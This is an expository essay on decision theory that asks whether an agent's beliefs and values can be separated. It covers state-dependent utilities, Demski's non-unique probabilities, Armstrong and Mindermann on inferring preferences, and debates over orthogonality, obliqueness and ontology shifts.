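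The neighbour's utilities depend on the state as well as on what he gets. A bar of chocolate that is worth 4 to both of them on a dry day is worth 4 to her in the rain but only 2 to him. Taylor writes the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, which works only if the weather counts as part of the outcome.

Leonard Savage's theory of choice derives unique probabilities by ruling out such utilities. As *Context-dependent Utilities* explains, one of his axioms requires that a person's preference between two fixed outcomes doesn't depend on which event occurs. If her preferences also satisfy his other axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them when combined with utilities that are the same in every state.

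But the axiom restricts only the order of a person's preferences. If the neighbour prefers chocolate to chewing gum on dry days, he also prefers it on wet days, because halving both utilities keeps their order. His choices therefore satisfy the axiom. Savage's theory would describe both people as thinking that rain is 50% likely, which is wrong in the neighbour's case.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue in *State-Dependent Utilities* that even the unique probability depends on which outcomes we assume are worth the same in every state. Suppose a trader doesn't mind whether she gets £10 if the government wins an election or £10 if it loses. A pound will buy one euro if the government wins and two if it loses. If a pound is worth the same to her either way, she must think the government has a 50% chance of winning. But £10 will be €10 if it wins and €20 if it loses, so if a euro is worth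 the same to her either way, she must think a win is twice as likely as a loss, a chance of about 67%. We can't tell from her bets which currency to use. We would have to know something else about her, such as where she shops.

### Probabilities that preferences don't fix

In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, an agent ranks events, including its own actions, instead of choosing between prizes that depend on the state of the world. Each event has a probability and a value, which is the utility the agent expects if the event happens. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that an agent's preferences don't determine a single probability function in this theory.

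Abram Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, gives the example of a traveller at a fork. In one possible world, the left path leads to a rich city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The worlds are equally likely, and the traveller doesn't yet know which path he will take. Demski draws each event as an arrow, with its probability as one coordinate and its probability times its value as the other, and rotates all the arrows together. A simpler change has a similar effect:

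new probability = old probability × (1 − ½ × old value)

new value = old value / (1 − ½ × old value)

| Event | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left, finds the city | 25% | 1 | 12.5% | 2 |
| Goes right, meets bandits | 25% | −1 | 37.5% | −0.67 |
| Goes right, finds the village | 25% | 0.5 | 18.75% | 0.67 |
| Goes left, finds the swamp | 25% | −0.5 | 31.25% | −0.4 |

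In each row, the probability times the value stays the same. Going left was worth 0.25 and is now worth 0.29, while going right was worth −0.25 and is now worth −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. He also ranks every other combination of these events as before, because the new value always rises with the old one.

His new beliefs are odd, though, because his choice of path is now evidence about which world he is in. If he learned that he was going left, he would lower his probability that the city is on the left from 50% to 29%, and if he learned that he was going right, he would raise it to 67%. A reader asked Demski how a choice could be evidence about an unrelated fact. Demski agreed that this was weird, but said that it follows from the theory and that using axioms to forbid it would be cheating. He concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless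 in isolation". He finds it somewhat more natural to think of an agent's probability for a world as a measure of how much it cares about what happens there.

This conclusion depends on treating preferences as the only evidence about the agent. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes, the probabilities become unique if the agent also judges which events are more likely than others. If the traveller judges that he is just as likely to go left in one world as in the other, the new probabilities are wrong. The agent's probabilities are also unique if his utilities have no limit in either direction. The change above would give a negative probability to any event with a value above 2, and any similar change would do the same at some high or low value.

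Another reader objected that if we start with only preferences, "probability" is just a name for one of the numbers we derive from them. A third compared Demski's rotation with the *risk-neutral* probabilities that banks use to price investments, which give extra weight to states in which money is more valuable, such as a crash. These feel like ordinary probabilities to the people who use them daily. But a banker who prices an investment as if a crash had a 10% chance can still believe that the chance is 5%, so her use of the 10% figure doesn't show that she lacks a separate forecast.

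### When the agent may be making mistakes

The woman with the umbrella and the traveller both choose perfectly, given their beliefs and utilities. With real people, an observer also has to work out what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that one can't do this from behaviour alone. They use a reward function to stand for what a person wants, and call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a "planner". The planner therefore includes all of a person's biases as well as her search for plans.

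Suppose a woman always takes sugar in her tea. She might like sugar and choose what she likes best, hate it and choose what she likes least, or want nothing and take it by reflex. In general, a perfect maximiser of a reward *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* do the same thing in every situation. Every policy is compatible with every reward function, because the planner might ignore the reward.

One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this doesn't help:

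1. A short program can work out the policy from a planner and a reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can also turn the policy into the explanation that the woman wants nothing and acts by reflex. This explanation is therefore about as simple as any can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more lines. If it is simple to say that she likes sugar and usually gets what she likes, it is about as simple to say the opposite.

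A sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the reflex, because it has to specify the size of each bias and what counts as a mistake. For example, an irrelevant number can change the price that people will pay for something, and this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. People's judgments about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures and can even change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture, because proving it would require a precise definition of "sensible", and such a definition would nearly solve the problem.

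The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why more data wouldn't help. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, no observation can change how likely one is relative to the other. This matters a great deal to a host who wants to make the woman tea she will enjoy, though not to someone who only wants to predict whether she will take sugar. If the host knows only her behaviour, then whatever he does, some reward function fits that behaviour and puts his result short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

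Even so, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. One might be that people don't usually choose the tea they hate. Asking the woman wouldn't remove the need for these assumptions, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions and enough data will make it possible to work out the rest.

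### Looking inside the agent

None of this shows that beliefs and values are mixed together inside an agent. Suppose one robot stores a 50% chance of rain and the woman's utilities, while another stores a 67% chance and her neighbour's utilities. The robots always act alike, but an engineer could tell them apart by reading the stored numbers.

She could also replace both evaluators with one that counts only money, then offer each robot a bet that costs £4 and pays £10 if the day is dry. The robot that stores 50% expects to gain £1 and accepts, while the other expects to lose 67p and refuses. Replacing the evaluators therefore reveals a difference that she could never have found by watching the robots.

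*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* likewise argues that descriptions can imply the same preferences without all being psychologically equivalent.

There is also reason to expect many agents to store a probability close to 50%. If half of all days are wet and a world model learns only from its prediction errors, as Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's does, it will settle near 50% whatever the agent's utilities are. There is less reason to expect this of a system that learns only from reward, because it would get exactly as much reward with the neighbour's numbers as with the woman's.

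The case of the sugar is different. If values are whatever makes an agent favour some outcomes over others, the perfect maximiser of *R* and the perfect minimiser of −*R* have the same values, described in two ways. The two descriptions of the woman differ only if liking sugar involves something more, such as enjoying the taste. Researchers could then look for signs of pleasure or disgust in her brain, though they would have to make assumptions about what those signs mean.

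Looking inside an agent may also show that it has no separate parts for beliefs and values. A program that stores a ready-made response for every situation may contain no number for the chance of rain. A language model's word probabilities are both its predictions and its policy, and researchers haven't always found a goal they could edit in the networks they have studied. So beliefs and values can be separate in some agents but not in others, and behaviour alone may not show which kind an agent is.

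### Do values stay fixed as intelligence grows?

An agent could have separate beliefs and values today and still not keep its values fixed as it becomes more intelligent. Writers on AI safety usually discuss this in terms of the orthogonality thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two versions:

- *Weak orthogonality*: there could be arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal.
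- *Strong orthogonality*: making an intelligent agent that pursues a given goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it.

He supports the thesis with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make lots of paperclips without special difficulty, so an agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could too. Taylor broadly accepts this, but observes that the story relies on the duality of belief and value, since it substitutes a strange belief about aliens for a strange value.

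Taylor calls the view at the other extreme the *diagonality thesis*, that the goals of agents converge as they become more intelligent. In 2024, she proposed the *obliqueness thesis*, which rejects both diagonality and strong orthogonality. She argues that agents don't tend to divide neatly into a belief-like part that converges as intelligence increases and a value-like part that is independent of intelligence. In her view, thinking more changes an agent's values, but doesn't necessarily make them converge with those of other agents.

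One of her arguments concerns *bounded rationality*, the reasoning of agents with limited computing power:

1. Calculating expected utility exactly takes too much computation in a complicated world, so the beliefs and preferences of less intelligent agents fall far short of the theory.
2. More intelligent agents come closer to it, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences.
3. Values therefore tend to change in a certain direction as intelligence increases, which contradicts strong orthogonality.

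Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10p to exchange any drink for one he prefers. After three exchanges, he has spent 30p and is holding the drink he started with. Becoming consistent would save him money, but he could do that by putting either tea or cocoa first, so highly intelligent agents could still want very different things. The argument shows more about the form of an agent's values than about what it values. Still, to become consistent, the man has to give up at least one of his preferences, and which one he gives up may depend on how he thinks it over, so we can't assume that he had his final ranking all along.

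A reader objected that people often have goals they can't achieve, so a goal needn't suit its owner's abilities. Taylor replied that she meant goals that an agent can't even have without a certain level of intelligence. For example, an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The reader accepted that this was a different point, about understanding a goal rather than achieving it. Taylor's point counts against the idea that any mind could have any goal, but not against weak orthogonality, which only requires that sufficiently intelligent agents could have any goal.

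### Beliefs that never settle

Taylor's next argument uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. The market prices serve as the algorithm's probabilities. Taylor treats it as one of the best available models of how an agent with limited computing power should reason, and argues as follows:

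1. No proof can settle some statements, and their probabilities can end up at many different values. Some beliefs therefore don't converge.
2. Even these beliefs change as the algorithm thinks longer. It can't easily tell in advance which statements are beyond proof, and it keeps making its probabilities more consistent with one another.
3. If an agent uses the same method to judge how good outcomes are, its judgments of value will also change with thought.
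4. The agent therefore has no obvious part that is both value-like and unaffected by intelligence.

Another reader thought strong orthogonality already allowed for such cases. If achieving a goal depends on a statement that no proof can settle, the difficulty comes from the goal itself, and the thesis is only that there is no *extra* difficulty. Taylor's argument also depends on step 3. A designer could build an agent that reasons about everything else by logical induction but scores outcomes with a fixed program, such as one that counts paperclips. The argument therefore shows how values and beliefs may be inseparable, but not that they have to be. However, the fixed program would still depend on the world model to recognise a paperclip.

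### When the world model gets new categories

A world model sorts things into kinds, and philosophers call such a scheme an *ontology*. Suppose a man who thinks whales are fish has sworn never to harm a fish, and then learns from biology that whales are mammals. He could go on protecting everything he used to call a fish, or protect only what biologists call fish, and the biology he learned doesn't determine which of these he cared about.

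Taylor's argument from ontology has four steps:

1. An agent's values refer to the categories in its world model.
2. More intelligent agents tend to replace their categories with more realistic ones.
3. Nobody knows a satisfactory general way to translate values from the old categories into the new ones.
4. Becoming more intelligent is therefore likely to change an agent's values, contrary to strong orthogonality.

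Translation is easy when the new model only adds detail. If the fisherman learns how many bones a cod has, he still knows what a cod is. Taylor compares the harder cases to discovering that a house has more rooms than expected, with different doors between them. The old floor plan then fits the new one only if it is distorted. An agent could choose the translation that distorts least, but she suspects that choosing how to measure distortion would be another matter of preference.

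The third step is the weakest. A reader replied that the failure to find a good translation so far is very weak evidence that none exists, and that there might be a general method for moving values from any ontology to any other. Taylor said she would change her mind if someone found one. The fisherman could also keep a list of the creatures he used to call fish and go on protecting those. This would preserve his old values in most cases, but wouldn't help him with a creature he had never seen.

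If Taylor is right, replacing an agent's world model could cause as much trouble as replacing its evaluator. Giving the fisherman a biologist's world model would also require rewriting his evaluator, because "fish" would no longer mean the same thing.

### How much do the critics and defenders disagree?

In a later online debate, an essayist argued that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself, so a highly intelligent agent is unlikely to keep a pointless goal. A defender of orthogonality replied that this was no objection to the thesis, because both versions of it concern what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. The defender accepted that some goals are obviously more likely than others to arise when people train systems or let them compete.

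The defender wasn't sure that strong orthogonality is true, however, and suggested a goal that poses a difficulty for it: to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This goal can be stated briefly, but the false belief could interfere with the agent's other calculations. Another participant thought that a goal could stay fixed forever if it were simple enough to build into a computer chip, but that more ambitious goals might contain contradictions that nobody notices until an agent pursues them.

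The essayist also suggested that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that its goal was an accident of its training. Someone answered that people know their values are products of evolution and care about them anyway. An agent might have reason to revise a goal that no longer makes sense after its ontology changes, but learning where a goal came from is not by itself a reason to drop it.

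Taylor describes how far thinking changes values as an angle, where 0 degrees means that goals converge completely and 90 means that they are independent of intelligence. She guesses about 3 degrees, while one reader guessed 60. Taylor admits that it isn't clear what such an angle would measure, so no one could test which guess is closer.

### Caring and the division of possibilities

An agent has to divide up the possibilities before it can assign them probabilities or utilities. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values lie partly in how they make this division. She describes Masha, an atheist who grew up in an observant Jewish family and no longer believes that she should keep meat and dairy apart. But when Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether she wanted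 something spicy, she might eat a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life.

Aronowitz contrasts Masha with robots that work in a hedge maze. A robot that trims the hedges has to represent their height, while one that only has to find its way out needs just a floor plan. If designers choose each robot's categories to suit its reward, the categories reveal its goal but add nothing to it. People's categories don't come only from their goals. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event seemed to begin. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which fits how the two languages describe movement. Categories can also outlast the values that produced them, because revising categories takes effort.

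Aronowitz argues from this that a person's categories are part of what she values and not just a sign of it. In her example, Hamza cares about birds and knows that visibly coated windows are safer for them. But he thinks of windows only as single-glazed or double-glazed, so he buys a set that is worse for birds than others he could have bought. The usual view is that he has the right values and should change his categories. Aronowitz thinks he is ambivalent about birds and could become consistent by changing either his values or his categories. Likewise, on her view, a man who picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by what matters to birds would gain some reason to start caring about them.

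Aronowitz makes a good case that categories have a history of their own, but it is harder to show that they are values. The French speakers don't seem to care more about changes of direction. She also says she knows of no study that tests whether people's past values persist in their present categories. If everything that makes a person overlook a good option counted as a value, we would have to say that the businessman who never thought of a protest valued not protesting, when he may just have a poor plan generator.

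Someone could test this by mentioning the option that the person overlooked. Masha's friends, for example, could offer her a cheeseburger. If Hamza buys the coated windows as soon as a friend reminds him of them, he probably overlooked them only because of his old categories. If he still buys the other windows, although they cost the same and look no better, that is some evidence that he doesn't care about birds as much as he thinks.
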